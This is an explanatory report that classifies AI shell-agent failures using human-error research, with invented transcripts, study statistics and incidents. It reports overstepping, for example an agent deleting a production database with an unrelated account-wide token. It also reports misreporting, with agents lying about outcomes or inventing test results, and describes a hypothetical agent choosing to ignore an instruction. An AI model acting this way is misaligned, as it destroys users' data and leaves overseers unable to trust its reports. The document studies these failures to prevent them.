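# Classifying the failures of AI agents in shell environments with human error research

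## Shell agents and the study of human error

A shell agent is a language model that works toward a goal by issuing command-line instructions and reading their output. The shell is the text interface that programmers and administrators used to run computers before there were windows and icons, and they still do much of their work in it. A person types a command such as `ls`, the computer prints the names of the files in the current folder, and the person types the next command. Coding assistants such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI now type these commands for many users. The result is usually what the user wanted, but occasionally an agent erases a home directory or an entire drive that nobody asked it to touch.

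Human error research is the branch of psychology and engineering that studies how competent people come to do the wrong thing. It draws on cases from cockpits, nuclear control rooms and everyday life, such as pouring orange juice into a coffee cup. Researchers classify failures by what went wrong in the lead-up to the act, because the resulting damage is a poor guide to the remedy. For example, one pilot may lose an aircraft by pulling the wrong lever and another by misjudging the weather. Levers of different shapes would have helped the first pilot but not the second. Similarly, an agent may delete a folder because of different kinds of error, each needing a different remedy. Agents also leave a far better record of what led to the error than most pilots do.

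### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, a program that runs the model's commands, returns their output and enforces permissions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a session works. The user starts the session in a project folder and states a task. The harness passes the task to the model, which replies with a structured request to run something. The harness runs it, perhaps after asking the user to approve (in "YOLO mode" the agent acts without asking), and returns the result to the model, which then issues its next request. A session may go through hundreds of these rounds.

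Most harnesses also have built-in tools for reading, writing and searching files. These tools cover a fixed set of operations, so the agent uses the shell for anything else. Its shell commands run with the user's privileges, so it can delete any file the user can.

The step-by-step record of a run is its transcript (papers also say trajectory or trace). Take an invented task. A user writes that the disk at `/srv` is nearly full, and asks the agent to delete all build logs older than 30 days, but first to copy those of release 4.2 to the archive disk. Build logs are text files that record each attempt to assemble a program from its source code. An uneventful run might go like this:

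| Written reasoning | Command | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Measure the disk before changing anything. | `df -h /srv` | 97% in use |
| List the logs older than 30 days. | `find /srv/logs -name '*.log' -mtime +30 > old.txt` | (nothing) |
| Save the release 4.2 logs first. | `cp -r /srv/logs/4.2 /mnt/archive/` | (nothing) |
| Delete the files on the list. | `xargs rm < old.txt` | (nothing) |
| Check that the space came back. | `df -h /srv` | 52% in use |

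The `find` line writes the names of the old logs to `old.txt`, and the `xargs` line passes them to `rm`, the command that removes files. Three of the five commands returned no text, including the one whose effect can't be undone.

### Silence, exit codes and the missing undo

A shell command can return ordinary output, error text and an exit code, which is a number that is by convention zero for success and anything else for failure. The shell does not print the exit code, so the model receives it only if the harness passes it on. The code describes how the command ended, not whether the task succeeded. For example, `rm` returns 0 after deleting the wrong files, and the search program `grep` returns 1 when it finds no match, which may be the result the user hoped for. When a user chains several commands with the pipe symbol, the shell by default keeps only the last command's code, so an earlier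 failure can go unnoticed.

O'Reilly's *File Management* has a good example of how printed output and silence together signal a command's result. A folder holds a file named `a confusing name`. The command `rm a confusing name` prints three error lines, one per word, because the shell splits the line at its spaces and `rm` looks for three separate files. With quotation marks around the name, `rm` deletes the file and prints nothing. If the folder also held a file called `name`, the unquoted command would delete that file, and the only sign would be one fewer error line.

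Unix programmers designed commands so that the output of one could serve as the input of another. A message such as "done" would end up in the next command's data, so many commands print nothing when they succeed. The lack of output is therefore little evidence that a command did what was intended. The fourth row of the transcript would look the same if `old.txt` had held the wrong names.

`rm` removes a file's name from the directory rather than moving the file to a trash folder as a desktop does. Once no name or running program refers to the contents, the filesystem treats the space as free and eventually writes something else there. Recovering the file requires a backup, a snapshot of the disk, or an earlier version in Git, the version-control system that most programmers use.

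Zhong and colleagues could estimate how often such a rescue exists. They collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, in which agents misused a filesystem; 207 of these described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Where a report showed whether recovery was possible, 40% of the harm was permanent (23% total loss, 17% partial), 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% was easy to repair. In 68% of the cases with a known reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and one announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People tend to file public reports when the harm is serious, so the permanent share among all agent mishaps is probably lower. The figure for unaware agents may also be distorted, but it is harder to guess in which direction.

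### Harm and failure

A destructive side effect is loss or corruption of data or service that the task did not call for. An agent can corrupt a file without deleting it, and in the reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed, harmful writes (44%) were slightly more common than deletions (39%). A database that no longer starts is a loss of service even if all its data is intact. The large number of files deleted in the transcript above is not a destructive side effect, because the user asked for the deletion. The study also leaves out reports in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. It does include leaked passwords and keys (17% of the total), which are serious harms but fall outside the definition because nothing is lost or corrupted.

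Failing the task is different from causing damage. An agent that gives up after the first `df` has failed but damaged nothing. An agent that frees disk space by deleting the release 4.2 logs without copying them would pass any test that only measures free space, even though it destroyed something the user said they wanted to keep.

### Slips, mistakes and the two gulfs

The most important distinction comes from the American psychologist Donald Norman, whose *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981) defined a slip as an action that is not what the person intended. He examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and traced them to three sources: a vaguely specified intention or a misjudged situation, the wrong routine becoming active (or the right one fading), and a routine being triggered at the wrong moment or not at all. In one slip caused by a vaguely specified intention,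 a man threw his dirty shirt into the toilet instead of the laundry basket, which was in another room. Both are open containers of about the right size.

Norman's 1981 article takes the intention as given and excludes errors of judgement in choosing goals, making decisions and solving problems. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, Norman calls these errors mistakes. The person sets the wrong goal or forms the wrong plan, then carries it out faithfully. One finds a slip by comparing the act with the intention, and a mistake by comparing the intention with the actual situation.

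This research included computer errors from the start. In Norman's collection, the largest group of mode errors, in which someone acts correctly for a state the machine is not in, came from people using computers. In one experimental text editor, typing the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the entire manuscript and then the means of undoing the damage. In November 1981 Norman criticized the Unix command line, essentially the interface that agents now use, in "The Trouble With UNIX", an article for the trade magazine *Datamation*. He complained that command names were terse and inconsistent and that the system gave users hardly any feedback. In *Important article about UNIX*, a user called gwyn (1981) alerted a mailing list of Unix experts to the article, noted a rebuttal by Mike Lesk, and granted that some of the criticisms resembled topics the list was already discussing. Norman wrote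 in the abstract of his 1983 follow-up, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, that many properties of existing systems are conducive to slips.

His next step was to spread a single action out into stages. A person's goals are psychological ("I want this letter to look better"), while a machine has only physical states and controls. Norman (1986), in *Cognitive Engineering*, described two gulfs between them. The gulf of execution runs from the goal to the exact operation that the machine accepts. The gulf of evaluation runs back from the state of the machine to a judgement about whether the person has reached the goal. Seven stages lead across and back, and *The Design of Everyday Things* assigns a type of error to each:

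| Stage | In the clean-up run | Norman's type of error | Category for a transcript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the goal | Free space on `/srv` | Mistake | Planning mistake |
| Form the intention | Save release 4.2, then delete old logs | Mistake | Planning mistake |
| Specify the action | Compose `xargs rm < old.txt` | Slip | Execution slip |
| Execute it | Issue the command | Slip | Execution slip |
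| Perceive the result | Register the returned text, or its absence | Slip | Misread feedback |
| Interpret it | Take silence to mean that `rm` removed the listed files | Slip | Misread feedback |
| Evaluate it | Compare the disk with what the user asked for | Mistake | Misread feedback |

The last column differs from Norman's scheme in how it treats errors in reading feedback. Norman counts a misperceived outcome as a slip and a wrong comparison with the goal as a mistake, so he has no separate category for these errors. Transcripts warrant one because the evidence is all in one place, in the output and the reasoning right after it. Splitting these errors between slips and mistakes would also hide their shared consequence, which is that an agent that misreads feedback loses its chance to catch whatever went wrong before.

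Failures in the third row can be either slips or mistakes. An agent slips if it composes a command that differs from what it meant. If it composes the command it meant but is wrong about what an option does, the failure is a mistake, because the plan itself rests on an error. Norman would have accepted this ambiguity, since shortly after counting four stages he wrote, "I do not believe that there really are clean, separable stages."

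He also saw that delayed feedback makes an action hard to evaluate. His refrigerator had two interacting controls and needed 24 hours to settle after each adjustment, by which time he no longer remembered what he had changed. Similarly, nobody may notice that an agent has deleted a file until a program tries to open it, possibly weeks after the agent's session has ended.

### Skills, rules and knowledge

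A plan can go wrong because someone applied a routine where it did not belong or reasoned from a faulty picture of the system. The terms for this distinction come from Jens Rasmussen, who worked at a Danish atomic energy laboratory. Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan* (2026) recounts that he had designed a reactor control room and studied how technicians trace faults in electronic circuits. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguishes three levels of performance. Skill-based behaviour, such as riding a bicycle, needs no conscious attention, and the rider cannot explain how it works. In rule-based behaviour, a person follows a stored procedure, learned from experience or from a source such as a cookbook. People can report the rule, but often they have not spelled out the goal. People use knowledge-based behaviour when they have no rule for the situation. They state a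 goal, make a plan and test it, either by trial and error or against a mental model of the system.

A person can use the same instrument reading differently at each of these levels. Rasmussen called it a signal when it guides a movement at the skill level, a sign when it triggers a rule, and a symbol when a person uses it to reason about what is happening inside the system. To show how hard it can be to switch from signs to symbols, he cited testimony from operators at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. One told Congress that he had interpreted a high level on a gauge as the emergency procedure had taught him to, and that "hardly any of the measurements that we have are direct indications" of the state of the plant. Another said that the crew had kept looking for the proper procedure, which nobody had written.

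Shell output can cause the same problem. Suppose the archive disk keeps its releases in a folder named `builds`, and the agent in the clean-up run copies the logs to `/mnt/archive/builds/4.2`. `cp` fails with an error message because `/mnt/archive/builds` does not exist. An agent that takes the message as a sign applies a familiar rule: it creates the missing folder and repeats the copy, which now works. An agent that takes it as a symbol would ask why the folder is missing, and might discover that the archive disk is not connected. If so, the folder the first agent created is on the computer's own drive, and the copied logs are no safer than the originals.

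The skill level transfers least well to agents. Rasmussen had the body and its senses in mind, and he admitted that even in people the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is unclear and shifts with training and attention. The nearest equivalent seems to be a familiar command that an agent issues without reasoning first. The categories do not depend on whether anything inside the model corresponds to human automaticity.

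### Lapses, violations and latent conditions

James Reason, a British psychologist who had worked out the division into slips and mistakes with Norman, built his own model of error on Rasmussen's three levels. His book *Human Error* (1990) adds distinctions that the table of stages lacks. Reason separated slips, which show in an outward action, from lapses, which are failures of memory and may not be visible. He divided mistakes into rule-based ones (applying a good rule in the wrong situation, or applying a bad rule) and knowledge-based ones. He also separated violations from errors. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or practice that keeps a system safe, and except in sabotage, the person does not intend harm.

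Neither addition fits neatly into a stage. Norman places lapses at the transitions between stages, where an intention is lost before anyone acts on it. A violation need not involve a fault at any stage, since the violator may choose a sensible goal, type the right command and read the result correctly. Norman therefore leaves violations out of his account of error, but notes that they are an important part of the literature on accidents. A study of deleted files needs to include violations, as that literature does.

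Reason also distinguished active failures from latent ones. Active failures are errors and violations by people in direct contact with a system, and their effects appear quickly. Latent failures, the term he used in 1990, are weaknesses that designers and managers built in earlier and that stay dormant until a local event triggers them. He later called them "latent conditions". Examples include an untested backup and an account that lets an agent delete anything on the machine. Latent conditions can determine whether an agent's error wastes five minutes or destroys a company's records, but they do not explain why the agent erred.

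### One task, five ways to go wrong

The clean-up task can fail in any of the five ways, and each time the user loses something that the task did not require them to lose.

A planning mistake can produce exactly the same transcript. The folder `/srv/logs` also contains `billing.log`, a journal that a database reads at startup but has not written to for six weeks. The agent wrongly assumes that every name ending in `.log` belongs to a build log, so it puts the file on its list and deletes it as intended. The billing service fails at the next restart. The assumption about file names is a false premise, which is an unverified and untrue belief, about the task or environment, that a plan depends on.

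Now suppose that an earlier command had saved the names of all the logs, old and new, as `all.txt`. The agent writes that it will delete the files on the list of old logs, but it runs `xargs rm < all.txt`, which deletes this month's logs too. This is an execution slip, because the plan and reasoning were sound but the command did not match them. It resembles the shirt in the toilet, where the right action was also applied to a similar but wrong object.

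An agent can fail by misreading feedback even when its plan and commands are right. Suppose the archive disk fills up halfway through the copy. `cp` prints "No space left on device" and returns a non-zero exit code, but the agent still writes that the release 4.2 logs are safely stored and deletes the originals.

A lapse takes time to develop. The agent spends two hours on a permissions problem, and the harness makes room by summarizing the early part of the transcript. The summary omits the instruction about release 4.2, so the agent deletes every old log without mentioning that release in its reasoning. Zhong and colleagues found real cases in which this kind of summarizing removed instructions from an agent's context.

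The same deletion would be a violation if the agent still had the instruction in its context and chose to ignore it. The agent writes that the user wants release 4.2 copied first, but that the archive disk is slow and `/srv` is almost full, so it will skip the copy. It then deletes the same files with the same command as the agent whose summary had lost the instruction. The two runs differ by one sentence of reasoning, but they need very different remedies. A reminder would probably have saved the logs in the lapse, whereas the agent that skipped the copy already had the instruction.

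### Reasoning as evidence of intention

All of this requires some access to what the agent was trying to do. Norman needed the same information about people, so when he analyzed slips he used only cases that an observer or the person who made the slip had written down immediately, and he tried to get a record of what the person had been thinking. He still declined to publish percentages, because observers choose what they record. A shell agent's transcript often includes its thinking, and researchers could use a complete set of transcripts, unlike a collection of public complaints, to count each kind of failure.

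The working assumption is that an agent's written reasoning is evidence of its intention, but not proof. How much of the intention it reveals is still an open question. This evidence is likely to be thinnest for routine commands, since Rasmussen found that people cannot describe their own routine actions. In 11% of the cases with a known reaction, Zhong and colleagues judged that the agent had lied about what happened, for instance by inventing test results. What an agent wrote before a command is therefore better evidence of its intention than the explanation it gave afterwards.

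## Planning mistakes

A planning mistake is an action that an agent carries out as intended, but whose plan was wrong for the goal or the situation. Reason's 1990 definition, reproduced in the University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* for a course on patient safety, attributes the failure to the judgement used in choosing an objective or the means to reach it. The definition applies whether or not the actions then go to plan, so one command can contain both a mistake and a slip. For example, an agent might decide to delete the wrong folder and then mistype its name.

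In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, Reason identifies mistakes by asking whether the person intended to act, whether the actions went as planned, and whether they achieved the desired outcome. If only the last answer is no, the person has probably made a mistake.

Checking whether a plan fits the world is much harder than checking whether a command fits the plan. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014), a review of Reason's book *A Life in Error*, quotes Reason's remark that mistakes can pass unnoticed for long periods, partly because it is not always obvious what the ideal plan would have been. The transcript of the agent that deleted `billing.log` in the clean-up task contains no contradiction, so a reader who knew nothing about the billing database would find nothing wrong with it.

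### False premise, wrong goal, wrong scope, missing knowledge

The agent deleted `billing.log` because it wrongly assumed that every file with a name ending in `.log` was a build log. Reading the file would have corrected that assumption.

An agent has the wrong goal when it tries to achieve something the user did not ask for. The uneventful version of the clean-up run ended with the disk 52% full. An agent that thought its goal was to get the disk to 50% full or less would keep looking for files to delete, and might remove last month's database dumps. It could know what the dumps were and still delete them to reach 50%.

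An agent with the right goal can still get the scope wrong by planning to do more than the user asked. The user asked the agent to delete old build logs, which are in `/srv/logs`. If the agent searches all of `/srv`, it also finds the web server's access logs. It recognises them as access logs, but reasons that they are old logs too and deletes them. A plan can also cover too little, but then the agent usually just leaves the job unfinished.

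Missing knowledge means that the agent does not know how a tool or a technical field works. For example, the copying program `rsync` has an option, `--delete`, that removes everything at the destination that the source does not contain. Suppose the agent thinks this option removes the originals after the copy, and uses it when saving the release 4.2 logs to the top folder of the archive disk. The command then deletes every other release stored there.

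These forms of planning mistake need different checks. The agent can usually catch a false premise by running a command, because the premise is about the machine it is working on. Reading the manual would have explained `--delete`, which inspecting the disk could not have done. To check the goal or the scope, the agent has to reread the request or ask the user.

### Good rules in the wrong place

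Reason divides mistakes into rule-based and knowledge-based ones according to how the person arrived at the plan. In his example of a rule-based mistake, a family doctor sees a child with a fever during a flu epidemic and misses the meningitis. The doctor used a good rule, that fever during a flu epidemic means flu, but failed to spot the signs that it did not apply. A person can also apply a bad rule. For example, a technician who was rewiring a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Reason's third kind of rule-based mistake, failing to apply a good rule, can be a violation as well as an error.

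People make knowledge-based mistakes when they have no rule to apply. The name is confusing because these mistakes often come from a lack of knowledge. Reason contrasts two doctors treating patients with kidney disease. One uses the wrong formula to adjust the dose of an antibiotic, which is a rule-based mistake. The other, a junior doctor, makes a knowledge-based mistake by leaving the dose unchanged, not knowing that such patients need an adjustment.

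Most false premises seem to come from applying a good rule in the wrong situation. For example, files with names ending in `.log` are nearly always logs, but an agent that relies on this rule will misjudge the exceptions. Missing knowledge is harder to classify. An agent that confidently misremembers what `--delete` does applies a bad rule, while one that improvises with an unfamiliar backup program makes a knowledge-based mistake. Either kind of mistake can lead an agent to a wrong goal or scope.

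James Reason thinks that nearly all human errors arise because something needed for correct performance, such as a memory, a perception or a piece of knowledge, is incompletely specified. The mind then defaults to a response that is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. This also describes much agent behaviour fairly well, whatever happens inside the model. Such errors are hard to train away because the default response is usually correct.

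### Causes of failure in 1,184 runs

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted the causes of failure in command-line transcripts. It used Terminal-Bench, a set of 240 tasks, each with a written instruction, an isolated computing environment and automatic tests of the final result. The study covered 21 systems, pairing each of seven models with three harnesses (MiniSWE, OpenHands and Terminus2). The researchers collected 3,843 completed runs, most from earlier published work and the rest their own. To compare the systems on the same tasks, they kept only the 89 tasks that all 21 had completed. This left 1,794 usable transcripts, of which 610 were successes and 1,184 were failures.

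For each failed run, the study looked for the decisive error, the one that determined the failure when judged in hindsight from the whole run. These errors came early, at a median of step 7. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels with supporting evidence, and two people checked each draft against the full transcript and decided the final label. The last column of the table, which is not from the study, gives the nearest category in this report's terms.

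| Group | Cause of the decisive error | Definition | Share of failed runs | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic (57.9%) | False premise | Acts on an unverified assumption about the task or environment | 30.7% | Planning mistake |
| | Specification neglect | Ignores or forgets a stated requirement | 14.9% | Lapse or violation |
| | Output misreading | Misinterprets output or an error message | 4.4% | Misread feedback |
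| | Ignored signal | Continues despite evidence against its assumption | 4.1% | Misread feedback |
| | Premature action | Acts before basic verification | 3.7% | Planning mistake |
| Competence (32.8%) | Knowledge gap | Lacks knowledge of the field, tool or programming interface | 24.0% | Planning mistake |
| | Capability limitation | Chooses a reasonable strategy but cannot carry it out correctly | 8.8% | None; some may be execution slips |
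| Environment (9.4%) | Environment blocker | Meets an external obstacle | 8.8% | None |
| | Other | Fits no other row | 0.6% | None |

The researchers call an error "epistemic" when the information needed to avoid it was available, but the agent ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. This is not the same as a planning mistake. False premises, premature actions and knowledge gaps add up to 58.4%, which is close to the epistemic total but covers a different set of runs. This sum is only a rough estimate of the share of planning mistakes. The study has no row for a wrong goal or a wrong scope, and the annotators probably filed such runs under false premise or specification neglect.

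Gemini 2.5 Pro, running in the MiniSWE harness, formed one of the false premises while trying to create a shared folder, `/srv/shared`, with particular access rights. It began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got the reply `sudo: not found`. This means only that `sudo` is not installed, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission. It eventually built the folder inside its own home directory, where it was no use.

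The home directory was `/root`, which belongs to the administrator, so the agent had full rights from the start. Running `whoami` would have confirmed this. The agent had also already created the right folder. Its second command was `mkdir -p /srv/shared && sudo groupadd research`, and the shell runs the part after `&&` only if the part before it succeeds, so the error about `sudo` meant that `mkdir` had worked. One could also classify this run as misread feedback, since the false belief came from an error message.

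Epistemic errors were the largest group in all 21 systems, but their share ranged from 44% for Qwen3 Coder in OpenHands to 80% for Claude Sonnet 4 in Terminus2. The harness made a considerable difference, as the same Claude model had a share of only 57% in OpenHands. The two annotators agreed well on causes, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.83 (this measure corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). However, both worked from a draft written by a model, which may have made their answers more similar.

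These percentages come from seven models released in 2025, and Zhao and colleagues started collecting runs in May of that year. The 21 systems passed between 19% and 45% of the tasks, and today's agents do far better. The mix of causes may also have changed. If newer models know their tools better, knowledge gaps should cause fewer failures, and false premises could now account for a larger share of those that remain.

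### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion about 30 hours later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. It ran into a credential mismatch while working in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, the storage that the hosting company Railway attaches to a database. To do this it needed a token, which programs use like a password, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. It sent Railway the deletion request with one `curl` command, and the deletion took nine seconds.

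Published accounts disagree about which credential the agent used and how the backups were lost. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found an Amazon Web Services key, deleted the database, and then searched for the backups and deleted those too. Smith's article draws on an interview with the head of a company that sells credential security. The two parties involved, Crane and Railway, both reproduce the same command, which contains a Railway token. Both also say the backups disappeared along with the volume, without a second search. Railway's account is in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

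The agent's token could delete production data, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether narrower tokens were available. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and writes that every Railway token has full powers. Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, including some limited to one project or environment, but acknowledges that the steps for creating a token did not make the choice obvious. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account.

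When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It had not checked whether other environments used the same volume and had not read Railway's documentation. Its plan depended on at least four beliefs, but the agent stated only the one about staging. The others are inferences from what it did.

| Belief | Available check | Actual situation |
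|---|---|---|
| Deleting a volume is a sensible way to fix a credential mismatch | Compare the credentials, or ask Crane | Nobody had asked for a deletion |
| The token is suitable for this job | Find out what it was for and what it could reach | Crane had made it for web domains, but it covered the whole account |
| The deletion will affect staging only | Look up which environments use the volume | The volume held the production database |
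| The deletion is an acceptable risk | Read the documentation for the delete command | The command took effect at once and offered no undo |

In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about a volume deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee quoted the documentation's warning that the command "will permanently delete the volume and all its data". Railway's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through its website.

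The agent's belief that its action would affect only staging did the most damage. If it had been true, the agent would have destroyed only test data, though still with a token it should not have used. The belief relied on a reasonable rule that did not apply here. As Abdelwahab explains, Railway's environments are meant to keep an action in one from affecting another. But the agent's request identified a volume by its number and carried a token for the whole account, so the boundary between environments gave no protection.

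This reading relies on the agent's explanation after the event, which is weaker evidence than reasoning written before the command. The command is consistent with that explanation, since it specified one volume and Railway deleted that volume. But if the agent had meant to enter a different volume's number, the failure would be a slip. The agent also quoted rules against guessing and against unrequested destructive commands, so the failure could arguably be called a violation too.

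On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental counters to pick up cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the whole database and extended the 48-hour recovery period to deletions like this one. Reason warns against assuming that a terrible outcome must come from an equally terrible error, and in this case an ordinary guess about staging did serious harm because of the circumstances.

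### The live database used as scratch space

A newer model made a similar error three months later. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that a developer connected Claude Opus 5 directly to the live database of a personal website and let it fix problems with its structure. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of that structure. To do this, Prisma can rebuild an old version in a "shadow" database, which it empties first. The agent had entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma emptied the live database.

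Prisma reset all 22 tables, which deleted users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The agent then stopped, told the developer that the database was destroyed and accepted the blame. The developer could restore most of the data from backups and other sources.

Antipov writes that the agent mistook the live database for a temporary one, which would be a false premise. But the agent may have known that the address was live and not known that Prisma empties a shadow database. That would be missing knowledge, an easy mistake to make because a command called `diff` sounds as if it only reads. Checking the address would have prevented the first mistake, and reading the manual would have prevented the second. The agent's admission of fault doesn't show which mistake it made, but any reasoning it wrote just before the command might.

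### The directory that looked temporary

Suppose a user writes only that `/srv` is full and asks the agent to free some space. The agent finds a 60-gigabyte directory, `/srv/tmp-render`, which nobody has changed for five months. It writes that this is a leftover temporary directory and deletes it, along with the only copy of a colleague's finished animation.

The command did what the agent intended, and the goal was the one the user had set. The failure is a false premise because the agent assumed, without checking, that the directory was temporary, and it was not. The assumption was still a good guess, since most directories with such names contain leftover files and the user had left the choice to the agent.

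Reason's definition of error excludes failures caused by chance. In the passages that Darby quotes, a pedestrian struck by falling space debris has not made an error, and a golfer whose bad shot bounces off a tree onto the green has not played correctly. Likewise, if `/srv/tmp-render` had contained only leftovers, the user would have been pleased, but the agent's decision would have been no better, because its quality depends on what the agent could have found out beforehand.

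Almost any fact on the disk was available to the agent, since it could have opened every file. Availability alone is therefore too strict a test, and the cost of checking has to count as well. Let *p* be the probability that the assumption is false, *L* the loss if the agent acts on it anyway, *q* the chance that a check would reveal the problem, and *c* the cost of the check. The check is worth making when

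*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

Suppose one such directory in 50 contains something valuable that would take 100 hours to replace, and listing the files would reveal this half the time. The expected saving from listing them is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 100, or one hour. Listing takes a few seconds, so skipping it was an error. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If only one directory in 5,000 were valuable, the expected saving would still be 36 seconds.

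Suppose instead that the agent did look. It found thousands of files with names like `frame_0001.tmp`, saw that no program was using them and no configuration file mentioned them, and had instructions to delete anything that looked temporary without asking. Deleting them would then be a reasonable risk, even though it turned out badly. Without those instructions, the agent should still have asked, because a question takes the user a minute and the loss would be permanent. An agent can reasonably assume far more when it can easily reverse an action. For instance, it may assume that the command `python` starts version 3 of the language, since a wrong guess usually produces an error message and the agent can try again. An agent that checked every assumption of this kind would struggle to finish its tasks.

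By this standard the PocketOS agent made a clear error, because it risked a company's database on a guess it could have quickly checked. For the animation, the record should include both the false premise and whether the agent skipped a worthwhile check. If it did, the remedy is to make agents check before they delete. Otherwise, more checking would not have helped, and the colleague needed a backup.

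People who label failed runs already know whether the agent's unverified assumptions were true. Zhao and colleagues assigned causes only to the decisive errors of failed runs, so their table omits unverified assumptions that proved true in successful runs. They found that 30.7% of failures began with a false premise. Measuring how often an unverified assumption leads to failure would also require counting such assumptions in the 610 successful runs.

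## Execution slips and lapses

A reader can find an execution slip by comparing the agent's written reasoning with the command that follows it, without knowing anything about the server. In the clean-up task, the agent wrote that it would delete the old logs and then passed the list of all logs to `rm`.

Slips are probably a minority of destructive errors. In 27 of the 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the agent understood the task but used a tool incorrectly. The agent pursued the wrong goal in 76 reports and did more than the user asked in 50. Some of the 27 tool errors were probably planning mistakes rather than slips, because the agent did not know how the tool worked.

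### The intention test

A failure is a slip if the command the agent issued differs from the one it meant to issue. If the two match, the failure is a planning mistake, because either the plan was wrong or the agent misunderstood what the command would do. For example, an agent that uses `rsync --delete` believing that the option removes the originals typed what it meant to type, so its mistake was in planning. Comparing the agent's intention with the command's effect would misclassify most planning mistakes as slips, since nearly every accidental deletion has an effect the agent did not want.

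An agent's written reasoning is often too vague to show whether a wrong command was a slip, since "clean up the old folder" fits many commands. If the agent used the same command correctly earlier in the run, or can explain it correctly in a new session, it probably knew how the command works, and a slip is more likely.

An agent's own description of its error is weaker evidence. In August 2026, a developer asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer, and it deleted the developer's profile folder and replied "Sorry, typo." According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook `/c/Users/harih/` for a misplaced copy of the backup. In a Unix-style shell on Windows, that path refers to `C:\Users\harih`, the real profile. A typo would be a slip, but if this account is right, the agent deleted the folder it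 meant to delete and was wrong about what the folder was.

### How the shell magnifies a small difference

The shell rewrites a command line before it starts the program. It splits the line into words at the spaces, replaces certain symbols with other text, and passes the resulting list to `rm`, which never receives the text the agent typed. Putting `printf '<%s>\n'` in front of a simple command shows the result without deleting anything, because `printf` only prints the words it receives. If the user's home directory is `/home/ana`, then `printf '<%s>\n' rm -r ~` prints `<rm>`, `<-r>` and `</home/ana>`.

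The commands in the table are safe to try only with `printf` in front. The option `-r` makes `rm` delete folders and everything in them. Many agents add `-f`, which suppresses confirmation prompts and some error messages.

| Small difference | Meant to delete | Command | What `rm` would delete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quotation marks | The folder `/srv/render old` | `rm -r /srv/render old` | The folder `/srv/render`, and anything called `old` in the current folder |
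| Unquoted tilde | A folder named `~` | `rm -r ~` | The user's home directory |
| Extra space | Files ending in `.tmp` | `rm * .tmp` | Every ordinary file in the current folder |
| Empty variable | The contents of the folder whose path is in `BUILD` | `rm -r "$BUILD"/*` | Everything on the machine that the user has permission to delete |
| Wrong current folder | The contents of `/srv/app/build` | `rm -r *` | The contents of whichever folder the shell is in |

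Quotation marks would have prevented the first two errors. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, malformed quoting caused an agent to wipe an entire drive. Quotation marks do not help with an empty variable, however. A variable is a name that stands for stored text. If nothing has set `BUILD`, the shell replaces it with nothing, leaving `/*`, which matches every ordinary file and folder at the top level of the disk.

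The failure in the last row is not necessarily a slip. In another of the reports, Claude Code was trying to empty the folder `Builds/Xcode`. The user interrupted it, the harness lost track of the current folder, and `rm -rf *` ran at the top of the project. The agent issued the command it intended, so the error was a false assumption about which folder the shell was in. Norman would have called this a mode error.

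Links are a separate hazard because whether a command follows them depends on the program and its options. A link is an entry in one folder that leads to a file or folder somewhere else. Suppose `/srv/mirror` contains a link to the folder `/srv/live`. The command `rm -r /srv/mirror` removes the link but not the live files. The search program `find` also stays out of `/srv/live` by default, but `find -L /srv/mirror` follows the link and lists the live files as if they belonged to the mirror. Adding `-delete` to the end of that command would erase them.

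### The folder named `~`

One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home directory instead, because it had not escaped the tilde. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, describes a similar case from November 2025 on its blog. Claude Code had created a folder named `~` by mistake and later ran `rm -rf ~` to remove it.

Such a folder can result from the opposite quoting error. In `mkdir -p "~/backups"`, the quotes stop the shell from expanding the tilde, so the command creates a folder named `~`. The agent could have removed it safely with `rm -rf ./~`, since the shell expands a tilde only at the start of a word.

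The plan to remove the stray folder was sound, so the failure is a slip if the agent knew what an unquoted tilde does. Another incident suggests that Claude did know. In December 2025 a user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and it ran `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, which deleted the home directory along with three project folders. When Claude later examined the log, it identified `~/` as "your entire home directory" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

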